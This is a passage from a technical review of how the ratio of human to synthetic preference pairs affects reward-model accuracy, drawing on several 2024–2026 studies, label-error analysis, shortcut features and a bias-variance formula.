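The individual accuracies are less precise than they look. Every accuracy for Gemini-Nano-1 in this comparison is a multiple of 1/256 (63.67% is 163/256). Either Shen and colleagues tested on only 256 pairs, or their software rounded each result to the nearest 1/256, as one common low-precision number format does. On 256 pairs, the 4.3-point gain from RMBoost would be 11 more correct answers, or about one standard error of the difference. On the full QA Feedback test set of 1,272 pairs, the same gain would be 2.3 standard errors. The agreement between rows is better evidence than any single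 row, but the rows are not independent because all the reward models trained on the same synthetic pairs.

Small changes in how Google made the pairs also mattered. When Shen and colleagues removed the list of quality points from RMBoost's prompt, the QA Feedback mixture scored 63.67%, the same as human data alone. They also generated pairs with two OpenAI models, and GPT-4's pairs gave a better mixture than GPT-3.5's in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.7 points. For Gemini-Nano-1 on QA Feedback, GPT-3.5's pairs left the mixture slightly below human data alone, while GPT-4's put it 2.4 points above. GPT-4's pairs cost about 25 times as much, $41 for the whole QA Feedback set against $1.64, so a developer with a fixed budget could buy far fewer of them and would end up with a very different ratio.

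The largest gain in the experiment came on the third dataset, Ultra Feedback, where RMBoost pairs raised Gemini-Nano-1 from 79.69% to 90.23%. GPT-4 supplied Ultra Feedback's labels, as Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues note in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024), although Shen and colleagues describe the original data as human-rated. The mixture therefore combines two synthetic sources, and its gain isn't evidence of how much human data to use.

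The benefit may also shrink in larger models. With Mistral-7B as the reward model, RMBoost data raised accuracy on TL;DR only from 74.65% to 75.01%.

### What ratio did Google use?

Shen and colleagues planned to use one synthetic pair for each real one. Filtering out low-quality synthetic pairs left synthetic data at 30 to 50% of the total, or a synthetic-to-real ratio between 0.4:1 and 1:1. They don't give the share for each method, but they report that a check on the labels rejected about 25% of RMBoost's pairs and under 5% of RLCD's. If both mixtures started at 1:1, that check would leave RMBoost's 43% synthetic and RLCD's 49%. This gap is probably too small to explain the differences in the table.

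Total dataset size was not fixed. If the mixtures kept all the real pairs, they were 43 to 100% larger than the real data alone, so part of RMBoost's gain could come from having more data. Extra data can't explain the whole gain, though, because the RLAIF mixtures also had more data and lost accuracy.

Shen and colleagues also tried mixing seven synthetic pairs with each real pair on QA Feedback and found that this could lower accuracy. They published no scores for this pilot and don't specify whether they kept all 14,982 real training pairs, which would have required about 105,000 synthetic ones. In another pilot, they used only synthetic data, about three times the amount of real data, and saw some improvement. They left that result out of their main experiments because they had filtered the pairs with hand-written rules. The two pilots suggest that a large synthetic set can hurt, but they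 don't show at what ratio the harm begins.

A later experiment found both gains and losses at 7:1. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) expanded 1,000 human pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset to 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 pairs, so the total again grew with the ratio. Each reward model picked the best of 16 answers to every test prompt, and a stronger reward model scored the chosen answers. Higher scores are better, but they have no natural unit.

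| How the extra pairs were made | Human pairs only | 1:1 | 3:1 | 7:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-trained reward model labels new answers | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 |
| The language model judges its own answers | 1.49 | 1.48 | 1.59 | 1.77 |
| The language model prefers whichever answer it was likelier to write | 1.49 | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| Learned variations on the human pairs | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.94 | 2.20 |
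| Random variations that ignore the structure of the data | 1.43 | 1.23 | 1.12 | 0.94 |

The last two methods generate new embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents each answer, rather than new text, and they keep the human label. The successful version, which Tao and colleagues call LENS, trains a small network to compress and reconstruct real answers, then adds a little noise to the compressed form. Its pairs are therefore closer to altered copies of human data than to pairs labeled by a language model.

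For the three methods that worked, 7:1 was the best ratio tested, and scores were still rising at that point. The two methods that failed were already below the human-only score at 1:1. Adding more pairs seems to have increased each method's gain or loss.

The gain in the first row may be somewhat overstated. One reward model labelled the pairs and another scored the results, so the gain could partly reflect biases that the two models share. Tao and colleagues also had only 1,000 human pairs, far fewer than Google, which left much more room for synthetic data to help.

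### The best amount changes with the number of human pairs

Hauptvogel and colleagues tested this directly, using very crude labels. With HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, they kept the original labels on a small part of each dataset and relabelled the rest with simple rules based on length, readability, variety of vocabulary and similar features. MT-Bench was too small to divide, so they kept the original labels on all its training pairs and applied the rules to about 24,200 newly generated pairs of answers. A statistical model combined the rules into one label and a confidence level for each pair. They trained reward models on the pairs with original labels plus varying numbers of rule-labelled pairs, adding the most confident ones first, so the training set again grew with the ratio.

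| Dataset and source of original labels | Original pairs | Agreement of rules with original labels | Best number of added pairs per original pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (people) | 1,448 | 53% | 0.7 |
| HH-RLHF (people) | 7,236 | 53% | 0 |
| HH-RLHF (people) | 14,472 | 53% | 0 |
| Ultra Feedback (GPT-4) | 968 | 57% | 2.2 |
| Ultra Feedback (GPT-4) | 2,419 | 57% | 0.8 |
| Ultra Feedback (GPT-4) | 4,828 | 57% | 0.1 |
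| MT-Bench (people) | 989 | 68% | 17 |

The best ratio fell as the number of original labels rose in both HH-RLHF and Ultra Feedback, which makes sense because poor labels help more when there are few good ones. The best ratio was much higher on MT-Bench, where the rules agreed with people more often. This also makes sense, since better labels are more useful however many original labels there are.

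The exact ratios deserve less trust. Hauptvogel and colleagues chose the best amount using the same test set on which they reported the score, which favours lucky results. On HH-RLHF, adding 0.7 pairs per human pair gained only 0.9 points, from 53.1 to 54.1, in a reward model that was barely better than guessing. The MT-Bench gain was larger, from 71.2 to 78.2, but that test had only 386 pairs. In a second version of UltraFeedback, with the preferences recalculated, the best amount fell from 0.4 added pairs per original pair to 0.1 and then rose to 0.2, rather than falling steadily.

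The rules are also a poor substitute for a current language model, which can assess the content of the answers. In one example, they ranked the reply "What year?" above the correct date after a user asked when Nebraska joined the union. A modern labelling model would probably make higher ratios worthwhile, but a developer with more human data should still expect to gain less from its labels.

### Spending the same amount of money

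Developers usually have a budget rather than a target ratio, and Banerjee and colleagues compared the sources by budget. They trained three chat models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on two tasks, giving helpful answers and summarizing Reddit posts. They measured quality by win rate, which is how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's response to a reference response on 2,048 test prompts.

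At equal cost, synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where the researchers trained models on each. A thousand dollars bought 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs. Most of the gain from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars, after which the win rate levelled off or fell. Human data helped little below $1,000, but results kept improving as more was added. At $13,000, or 10,000 pairs, human data overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen, but it never caught up on summarization.

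Those two curves show a cheap early gain from synthetic data and continued gains from human data, so splitting a budget between the two sources might provide both benefits. Banerjee and colleagues tested this by dividing $13,000 between them.

Because synthetic pairs are so cheap, even a 90/10 split in favour of human data would have left the human pairs outnumbered by about 14 to 1 on helpfulness. They therefore tested splits from 95/5 to 99/1. Synthetic summaries cost roughly twice as much as synthetic helpfulness pairs, so the same split gives a lower ratio on that task. At their prices, the money buys approximately the following numbers of pairs:

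| Human/synthetic split of $13,000 | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Ratio | Synthetic summary pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 9,500 | 63,700 | 6.7:1 | 33,500 | 3.5:1 |
| 96/4 | 9,600 | 51,000 | 5.3:1 | 26,800 | 2.8:1 |
| 98/2 | 9,800 | 25,500 | 2.6:1 | 13,400 | 1.4:1 |
| 99/1 | 9,900 | 12,700 | 1.3:1 | 6,700 | 0.7:1 |

The cost is fixed, but the total number of pairs varies, falling on helpfulness from about 73,000 to 23,000 as the human share of the budget rises. The number of human pairs hardly changes, so in practice the sweep tests the effect of adding different amounts of synthetic data to nearly 10,000 human pairs.

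Mixing usually produced a worse model than the better source alone. For Llama on summarization, every mixture had a win rate between 0.52 and 0.56, while human data alone reached 0.59 and synthetic data alone reached 0.72 for no more than $1,000. A developer who bought 9,900 human pairs and then added synthetic ones would therefore have done worse than with the human data alone, and worse than if they had spent less than a tenth as much on synthetic data alone. Qwen on helpfulness came closest to an exception. At both 96/4 and 98/2, one of the two training runs slightly beat the best human-only result, but the average of the two runs did not.

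Banerjee and colleagues compared each mixture with the best score that a pure source achieved at any budget. This gives the pure sources a small advantage, but one too small to explain a 16-point gap. They conclude that developers should commit to one source. However, their sweep stops at 6.7:1, so it doesn't show whether a few hundred well-chosen human pairs would improve a mostly synthetic dataset. They suggest testing this next.

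### Would a reward model have behaved the same way?

Google and Banerjee et al. both used human comparisons from the TL;DR dataset, and their mixtures had a similar ratio at the 99/1 split. RMBoost pairs made Google's reward models more accurate, while synthetic pairs made Banerjee et al.'s Llama model worse at summarizing. Both results may be right, because reward model accuracy and summary quality are different measures.

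Banerjee and colleagues trained policies, which are models that write answers, rather than reward models. They first trained each policy to imitate the preferred answers, then trained it with DPO, the method Meta used for EvalPlanner. A mixture therefore gave the policy two writing styles to copy, a problem that doesn't arise in the same way for reward models, which only score answers.

The length of the summaries suggests that something did go wrong at this point. Policies trained on human summaries wrote an average of 213 tokens (words or pieces of words), and those trained on synthetic summaries wrote 92. The mixed policies averaged 37 tokens, although a simple blend of the two styles should have fallen somewhere between 92 and 213.

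The choice of training method can reverse a comparison between human and machine labels. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), a small classifier learned from a few human labels and then labelled the rest of the training pairs. The baseline used 50,000 human labels, a hundred times as many. With DPO, the policies trained on machine labels did worse than this baseline. With IPO, another training method, human raters preferred the policy trained on machine labels in 76.2% of comparisons. The raters saw only 250 response pairs in all, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the reversal is large enough to be a good reason not to assume that results from one method apply to another, let alone to reward models.

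The AI judge is another limitation, though perhaps a smaller one. On 50 summary comparisons, it agreed with one human annotator 78% of the time and with the other 66%, while the annotators agreed with each other only 60% of the time. By this measure it was about as reliable as a person, but the sample was small and both annotators were on the research team. Google's tests on TL;DR and QA Feedback used human labels instead, which are closer to what a reward model has to predict.

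Banerjee and colleagues also ran each configuration with only two random seeds. The two runs gave similar curves, which makes the broad pattern fairly convincing, but two runs are too few to rank the splits. The experiment is therefore better evidence that mixing failed in this setting than that any particular ratio was best.

Their results for different human datasets are also relevant to reward models. Policies trained on Stanford Human Preferences, which infers preferences from Reddit votes, performed worse than the untrained model in all three model families. Filtering the posts by topic and score didn't fix this. If the human data in a mixture is that poor, raising its share will do harm whatever the synthetic data is like.

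### Changing the human share of a fixed set

The cleanest way to test replacement is to keep the prompts and answers the same and change only who labels them. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) ran this test at Microsoft with HH-RLHF and TL;DR. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled every pair, and human labels then replaced some of them. In the version that chose these pairs at random, the dataset stayed the same size.

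In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a reward model trained only on GPT-4o's labels scored 74.7% on HH-RLHF and 78.8% on TL;DR. Replacing a random 6 or 7% of the labels with human ones, for a synthetic-to-human ratio of about 15:1, added about one point on HH-RLHF and two on TL;DR. When the researchers chose which pairs people would label instead of picking them at random, the same amount of human labeling raised the scores to 89.6% and 88.0%.

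To choose the pairs, they trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and ranked the training pairs by how closely its scores matched each label. Wrong labels tended to rank lowest because they conflicted with the pattern in the rest of the data. They automatically reversed the lowest-ranked labels and sent the next-lowest pairs to human annotators. They then trained the next reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and the machine labels that ranked well, and started the cycle again.

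This targeted version changed the training set by dropping doubtful machine labels and repeating human ones. Accuracy on HH-RLHF reached 87.7% with these two steps, but without them it rose only from 75.0% to 75.8% over five rounds, by which time people had labelled a fifth of the pairs. So when all labels counted equally, going from 0 to 20% human labels made almost no difference, even though the method was picking the pairs most likely to need correction.

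Xu and colleagues also varied how many times they repeated each human pair, which is equivalent to changing the weight on the human data. Intermediate values gave better results than using each pair once or eight times. More repetition helped in the early rounds, when there were few human labels, but less worked better later, so Xu and colleagues recommend starting high and reducing the repetition as human labels accumulate. Driss and colleagues learn a separate weight for each example, and their weighted mixture beats both human data alone and equal-weight pooling.

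The accuracy figures in *RLTHF* have a serious problem, however. Before the experiments, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, reversed the labels it disagreed with (25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR), and treated the result as the human truth throughout. They did this to remove annotation errors, but it also makes the "human" labels easier for a reward model to predict. Their final reward model reached 91.8% on HH-RLHF, even though Anthropic's annotators agreed with one another only about 63% of the time on its helpfulness data. The targeted method probably benefits most, because it uses a reward model to find mistakes in labels that a reward model has already altered.

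They also trained policies on the data, and the win rate against a baseline model rose with the share of human labels. On HH-RLHF, it was 49.2% with GPT-4o's labels, 52.5% with 6% random human labels and 55.7% with all human labels. On TL;DR, it was 59.2%, 59.8% and 60.2%. Some mixture with more than 6% human labels might still beat all human labels, since each dataset was tested at only three proportions.

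The human share hardly mattered in a narrower task. *Weak Reward Model Transforms Generative Models into Robust Causal Event Extraction Systems* (2024) describes an evaluator that checks whether a model has correctly picked out causes and effects in a text. The researchers trained it on 30, 50 or 80% of the human labels and used a first version of the evaluator to label more examples. The extraction models trained with these evaluators scored 82.2, 82.1 and 81.7. The total amount of training data probably varied a little, because the researchers kept only the most confident three-quarters of the machine labels. Judging a short extraction is also much more clear-cut than choosing between two chat answers, so people and machines have less to disagree about.

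### Human data in repeated rounds

The human share may matter more when a model keeps labelling its own output. *SAIL* (2026) describes an image generator that produces images, ranks them and trains on the resulting preferences over several rounds. Without human preference pairs in the mix, performance dropped sharply in the second round. Images generated from different random seeds began to look alike, and the model became worse at telling good images from bad ones, so its next labels were less accurate.

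Meta's judge, by contrast, improved for five rounds on synthetic pairs alone. One likely reason is that Meta fixed the labels when it made the pairs and regenerated only the written judgements, so the judge's mistakes could not change which answer counted as better. In *SAIL*, the model's mistakes became its next training labels. *SAIL* gives neither a ratio nor a total size for its mixture, so it supports keeping some human data in a loop of this kind but does not show how much.

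## What does each source teach, inside and outside its own distribution?

Five rounds of training on synthetic reasoning pairs raised the accuracy of Meta's judge by about 12 points on the average of RewardBench's four categories, 5.5 points on HelpSteer2's validation split and 1.1 points on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human verdicts. The training data was the same each time, but the tests differed in how closely they resembled it and how much room they left for improvement. Raising one source's share of a mixture likewise tends to help on tests that resemble that source, can hurt on tests that resemble the other, and may do nothing on the rest.

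### Wrong labels and unusual answers

A synthetic pair can differ from a human one because its label is wrong or because its answers are unusual. Shen and colleagues define a re-weighting factor β as an example's probability in the synthetic data divided by its probability in clean human data. This ratio reflects both kinds of difference.

In the human data, a developer takes a prompt x, samples two answers y₁ and y₂ from a language model, and asks people for a label l. The probability of any one example is

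P(x) × P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x) × P*(l | x, y₁, y₂)

where P* is the chance that people would give this pair that label. In RLAIF, a language model supplies the label and everything else stays the same, so the first three terms cancel. Let p be the chance that people would give the label an example carries, and let ε be the chance that the labelling model reverses the human label. Then

β = [(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)] / p = (1 − ε) + ε(1 − p)/p

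Suppose the model reverses 10% of labels, and 99% of people would agree on which answer in a pair is better. Then β is 0.90 if the label is right and 10.8 if it is wrong, because people would give the wrong label 1% of the time and the model gives it about 11% of the time. On a pair that splits people 60 to 40, the two values are 0.97 and 1.05, so a reversed label hardly matters. Most of the distortion comes from errors on pairs where people agree.

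RMBoost works in the opposite order. The model writes y₁ as usual, picks a label at random, and then writes y₂ to fit it. This gives

β = P(l) × P(y₂ | x, y₁, l, instruction) / [P*(l | x, y₁, y₂) × P(y₂ | x)]

In the ideal case, β is exactly 1. Suppose half of the model's ordinary answers are worse than y₁, and the model draws only from that half when told to write a worse answer. Each of those answers becomes twice as likely. If the model picks the label "worse" half the time and people agree with it, β = ½ × 2 / 1 = 1. Real models behave differently. For example, if 1% of ordinary answers contain an invented date but 20% of deliberately worsened ones do, β for pairs whose worse answer has an invented date is ½ × 0.20 / 0.01 = 10.

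A wrong label and an unusual answer can therefore produce about the same β, but their effects differ. The wrong label trains the reward model to prefer the worse answer. The invented date trains it on a correct preference, but ten times too often, which leaves fewer examples of other mistakes. So it can be worth accepting a shift in the answers to get better labels. RLCD makes the same trade-off, but it writes both answers under special prompts, so both can drift from what a model would normally write, while in RMBoost only the second answer can.

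The exchange doesn't remove all label errors. Shen and colleagues drop the label terms from RMBoost's β, arguing that every pair can also enter training with its answers swapped. Swapping balances the labels across the dataset, but it doesn't change which of two answers people would prefer. If the model is meant to make an answer worse but improves it instead, P* is close to zero and β becomes very large, as in RLAIF.

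They measured β for RMBoost and RLCD, but not for RLAIF. RMBoost's median was closer to 1, though its values were more spread out. They interpret the spread as a sign of diverse answers. By their formula, it also means that some pairs are further from human data.

The labels may matter less than this analysis suggests. A quality check rejected about a quarter of RMBoost's pairs, but keeping the rejected pairs in the training data lowered a Gemini-Nano-1 reward model's accuracy by at most 1.2 points on any of three datasets. Either the check rejected many good pairs, or training on bad pairs did the reward model little harm.

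### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Reward models tolerate random label errors well. If a fraction p of people prefer an answer and every pair has the same error rate ε, a Bradley-Terry model with enough data learns to predict (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) instead of p. For example, if 90% of people prefer an answer and 30% of labels are reversed, the prediction falls from 0.90 to 0.66. The prediction is less confident but still favors the same answer, as it does for any error rate below one half.

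In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed labels at random in four preference datasets. With 30% of labels reversed, their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and the predicted probabilities clustered around one half. Those percentages slightly overstate the models' robustness, because guessing already scores 50%. A model that drops from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

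A language model's errors are usually less random. If it always prefers the longer answer, it mislabels every pair where the shorter one is better, and the reward model learns to prefer the worse answer in those pairs.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias in AI labels as any gap between the model's preference probability and people's on the same pair. Gaps affect accuracy most when they put the two probabilities on opposite sides of one half. Two synthetic datasets with 10% wrong labels can have very different effects, depending on which pairs are mislabeled. Scattered errors might barely lower accuracy on any test, while errors concentrated on pairs with a short correct answer could ruin accuracy on a test made of such pairs and barely affect other tests.

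### Meta's results by type of prompt

Wang and colleagues trained four judges on four kinds of pairs and tested each judge on RewardBench. The safety pairs came from HH-RLHF with their human labels, and the maths labels came from the known solutions to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Only the coding and reasoning pairs had labels that depended on a language model writing a worse answer, though Wang and colleagues describe all four kinds as synthetic.

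| Training pairs | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Safety (human labels) | 97.2 | 55.4 | 87.0 | 78.8 |
| Maths (known solutions) | 96.1 | 58.8 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| Coding (synthetic) | 96.6 | 55.9 | 85.3 | 79.7 |
| Reasoning (synthetic) | 97.5 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 |

Safety pairs gave the best Safety score and maths pairs the best Reasoning score, which fits the paper's conclusion that each source generally improves the categories related to it. But coding pairs raised Safety by 16.1 points, almost as much as the 17.8 points from safety pairs, so most of the improvement in Safety probably came from training on preference pairs of any kind.

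The sources differ most on Chat Hard. Reasoning pairs raised the score by 11.7 points, or 53 of 456 test pairs. That is nearly four standard errors of the difference, so the gain is convincing. Safety pairs lowered the score by 3.5 points, or 16 test pairs, which could be chance because it is only about one standard error.

One possible reason is that some Chat Hard pairs resemble Meta's reasoning pairs. In about half of Chat Hard, the rejected answer responds to a similar but different instruction, which is also how Meta made its rejected answers. But Meta appears to have built its coding pairs the same way, and the judge trained on those scored only 55.9, so the method of construction can't be the whole explanation. Another possible reason is that the judges trained on different numbers of pairs, which Wang and colleagues don't report.

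The two sources in Meta's ratio sweep, HelpSteer2 and the synthetic reasoning pairs, produced almost the same Chat Hard score when used alone. Varying the ratio of safety pairs to reasoning pairs could have changed that score much more.

### From synthetic pairs to human judgements

Meta's judge also became better at predicting human ratings that it had never trained on. Its accuracy on HelpSteer2's validation split rose from 65.5% to 71.4% over four rounds of synthetic training, then fell slightly to 71.0% in the fifth. The share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 56.5% to 60.6% over the five rounds. None of the prompts, answers or preference labels in its training came from HelpSteer2, so at least some of what it learned from synthetic pairs carried over to data outside its training distribution.

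The split has only about 530 pairs, so each score has a standard error of about two points. The full gain is about two standard errors of the difference if the errors are independent, and more if the judges tend to get the same pairs wrong. Wang and colleagues don't report how a judge trained on HelpSteer2 itself scored on this split. Without that number, we can't tell how much of the possible improvement the synthetic pairs provided.

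On MT-Bench, agreement with people rose from 77.8% before training to 78.9% after five rounds. Scores in individual subjects changed more. Coding rose from 73.8% to 81.8%, and maths, reasoning and humanities each rose by about 2.5 points, while role-play fell from 78.8% to 75.2% and writing from 70.0% to 68.5%. This is roughly the pattern one would expect after training on reasoning prompts alone. The figures for single subjects are rough, however, because coding varied between 75.8% and 82.6% from one round to the next.

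The average gain may have been small because the test left little room for improvement, not because the synthetic pairs were irrelevant. People often disagree about chat answers, and GPT-4 agreed with them only 79.1% of the time on the same test. This could also explain why the agreement of Meta's later J1 judge with Arena's users barely rose.

### Shortcuts in the training pairs

Reward models can also learn shortcuts, which are surface features that predict the label in training without making an answer better. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) studied a cheap way to create synthetic pairs that makes shortcuts more likely. A large model and a small model answer the same prompt, and the developer labels the large model's answer as better without checking.

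Take a feature such as bullet points, and let a and b be the shares of the two models' answers that contain it. Someone who looked only at that feature, and guessed when it didn't separate the answers, would identify the preferred answer with accuracy

½ + ½ |a − b|

When synthetic pairs always label a large model's answer as better than a small model's, a reward model can learn to prefer whichever answer has bullet points. If the large model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the small one in 30%, this rule matches the label 75% of the time, counting random guesses when both answers or neither have them. Collecting more of these pairs doesn't help, because the two models' habits differ in the same way throughout the dataset.

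The shortcuts in real pairs were just as strong. The preferred answer was longer in 82% of pairs when Qwen3-4B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, and in 87% of pairs from two Gemma 2 models. In a comparison dataset with answers from many models and labels from an AI judge, it was longer in 55%. Pairs from the OLMo 2 family had almost no length gap, but formatting could still predict the label. A classifier given only features such as bold text and hash marks scored 83% on maths answers from one pair of models and 100% on those from another, where guessing scores 50%.

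The trained models' implicit rewards were about 27% more accurate at identifying the preferred answer on the single-pair data than on the many-model data, but training on the single-pair data gave worse benchmark results. OLMo2-1B gained an average of 4.8 points from the many-model data and lost 0.1 from the single-pair data. Drawing the answers from nine models, still without a judge, raised the average score of three of the four trained models, but they remained well below the level reached with judged data.

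Curci and colleagues trained chat models with DPO rather than separate reward models, and they didn't remove the shortcuts one at a time to see which caused the harm. Their formula still applies to any set of preference pairs, including a mixture. If the longer answer wins 82% of synthetic pairs and 50% of human pairs, "choose the longer answer" is right for 77% of the pooled pairs at a 5:1 ratio of synthetic to human data, 66% at 1:1 and 55% at 1:5. Adding human data weakens the shortcut, but it still does better than chance at all three ratios.

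Diluting a shortcut with human data may not work if the two sources are easy to tell apart. Curci and colleagues point out that a model can learn one shortcut for maths and the opposite one for chat, so that neither shows up in the dataset as a whole. A reward model could similarly learn to favour length only in answers that look synthetic. Adding human data would then improve its accuracy on human-looking tests but leave the shortcut intact elsewhere.

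Human choices can also contain shortcuts. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a collection that Skywork used to train reward models. When only one answer in a pair was formatted as a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. They attribute these preferences to human annotators, but the collection also includes machine-made pairs, so the figure doesn't show which source is responsible.

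Researchers rewrote answers to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and compared how people and reward models judged them. The exaggerated features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. For lists, they disagreed only about 15% of the time because people liked the lists too, so a feature that looks like a shortcut may sometimes reflect a real human preference.

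Synthetic pairs also helped reduce the reward models' disagreement with people. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the exaggerated answer always loses, average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. RewardBench scores stayed about the same, so a developer who chose a ratio by RewardBench alone would have seen no reason to add these pairs.

Corrections for length bias can go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on maths answers that were correct but padded. An older model favoured the padding. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to prevent this, more often preferred a wrong answer when the correct one was long. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also warns that suppressing a preference for length can shift the reward model towards features that often accompany length, such as flattery and a confident tone.

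Fein and colleagues also found that rewards correlated slightly with how typical an answer was of each of ten language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. These preferences may come from training data written by those language models, or from the base model on which the reward model was built. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports lasting differences in values between reward models that were trained on identical data but started from different base models. A preference inherited from the base model might therefore persist at any ratio of synthetic to human data.

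Some benchmarks also contain shortcuts, which are surface features that predict the right answer. *UNMASK* (2026) reports finding them in every subset of RewardBench 2 except the one on precise instructions. In the Focus subset, most of them concerned the length and formatting of the rejected answer. A reward model that learned the same shortcuts in training would score well on that subset for the wrong reason. Scores can be inflated too when the AI judge is related to the model that generated the training data, a problem that *Preference Leakage* (2025) calls preference leakage.

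### Human and synthetic datasets on the same tests

Two comparisons from 2024 show how unevenly whole datasets transfer. Their reward models were small and are now dated, but few later experiments have tested so many combinations of training and test sets. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompt shift, where the questions are of a new kind, from response shift, where the questions are the same but a different model writes the answers. Its largest experiment combined the two by training on one dataset and testing on five others.

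These are the accuracies of a scoring model built on Gemma-2B. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and Nectar, and people labelled the rest.

| Trained on | UltraFeedback | Nectar | Arena | HH-RLHF | TL;DR | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena (people) | 66.2 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 54.2 | 58.7 | 59.1 |
| HH-RLHF (people) | 63.9 | 68.9 | 67.4 | 70.4 | 55.2 | 59.5 |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | 77.7 | 69.7 | 74.4 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 62.2 |

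On Arena's human judgements, the model trained on UltraFeedback matched the one trained on Arena's own data. UltraFeedback is about 15 times larger, which may have helped. On HH-RLHF, the UltraFeedback model was 12 points behind the in-distribution model, but the model trained on Arena's human data did even worse, at 54.2%, barely better than guessing. Human labels from one dataset can be a poor substitute for human labels from another, so "more human data" doesn't fully describe a mixture. Sharing a labeller didn't help much either. UltraFeedback has the same labeller as Nectar, but its model beat the HH-RLHF model there by only 0.8 points.

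A reward model's accuracy on its own dataset's test poorly predicted its accuracy on the other tests. Mistral-7B trained on Arena scored 78.8% on Arena's test and averaged 64.6% on the other five. Mistral-7B trained on HH-RLHF scored lower on its own test, at 72.3%, but averaged 68.1% on the other five. The two averages cover slightly different tests, since each leaves out the model's own.

A Gemma-2B model trained on HH-RLHF, a human source, scores 68.5 overall on RewardBench, and one trained on UltraFeedback, a synthetic source, scores 69.4. But the UltraFeedback model does much worse on Safety (52.4 against 74.1) and better on Reasoning (83.0 against 70.3). Lin and colleagues didn't train on mixtures of the two, and a mixture might beat both on some tests. Even so, a developer who mainly needs safety judgements would probably want a higher share of human data than one who mainly needs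 maths.

Shen, Sharma and Qin found a similar division of strengths. In their tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, UltraFeedback was best for Chat, SafeRLHF for Safety and HH-RLHF for Reasoning, regardless of the number of training examples. Adding more examples from the same dataset usually raised accuracy on that dataset's own test, but it often had no effect on RewardBench accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Training on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF produced better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

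The two teams got different results on Reasoning, where Lin and colleagues found that UltraFeedback did much better than HH-RLHF. The teams used different base models, and Shen, Sharma and Qin left out examples longer than 512 tokens, which may have removed many long worked solutions. Whatever the reason, a developer can't safely assume that a dataset will have the same strengths it showed in someone else's experiment.

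None of these comparisons separates the effect of the labels from that of the prompts and answers. Driss and colleagues avoid this problem by changing only the labels. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measure both effects in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained a small reward model on half of a dataset, used it to relabel the other half, and trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on the new labels. On the same dataset, the larger model was on average only 1.0 point less accurate than when trained on the original labels.

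On other datasets, the model trained on machine labels scored 6.4 points lower than a model trained on those datasets' original labels. Le and colleagues attribute 1.15 of those points to the machine labels. The other 5.2, more than four times as many, came from training on a different dataset and would have been lost even with original labels.

The ratio between the two shortfalls may be smaller when an outside language model does the labelling, because the labeller here had already learned from the same dataset and so probably shared more of the original annotators' preferences. Le and colleagues also tried a training penalty that keeps the reward model's internal representations close to those of the original language model. It reduced the shortfall from machine labels from 1.15 points to 0.23, but the total shortfall on other datasets was still 5.5 points.

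## Why should a best ratio exist, and can it be predicted?

A best ratio can exist because combining human and synthetic data can reduce the problems of each. Too few human pairs leave a reward model imprecise, while synthetic pairs pass on the labelling model's biases however many there are. In simple statistical models the best balance has an exact formula, but it depends on the amount of data and the bias of the synthetic part, so a balance tuned on a small dataset can do worse than human data alone when applied to a larger one.

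### Bias and variance with two sources

In *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu analyse the source-weighted loss, which gives weight α to the mean loss on synthetic examples and 1 − α to the mean loss on human examples.

The simplest case is estimating an average. Suppose that d numbers describe what people want from an answer, such as how much they value accuracy or brevity. Each of n human examples shows these true numbers plus random noise with a variance of 1. The m synthetic examples all show a second set of numbers, plus noise of the same size. Let B, the squared bias, be the sum of the squared differences between the two sets.

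With a squared-error loss, the weighted loss is lowest at

estimate = α × (synthetic average) + (1 − α) × (human average)

The synthetic average centres on the wrong numbers, which shifts the estimate by α times the gap and adds α²B to the expected squared error. Noise adds more. Averaging m examples leaves a variance of 1/m in each number, or d/m in total, and the weight α multiplies that by α². The human average contributes (1 − α)² × d/n in the same way. Adding everything up gives

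error = α² × (B + d/m) + (1 − α)² × d/n

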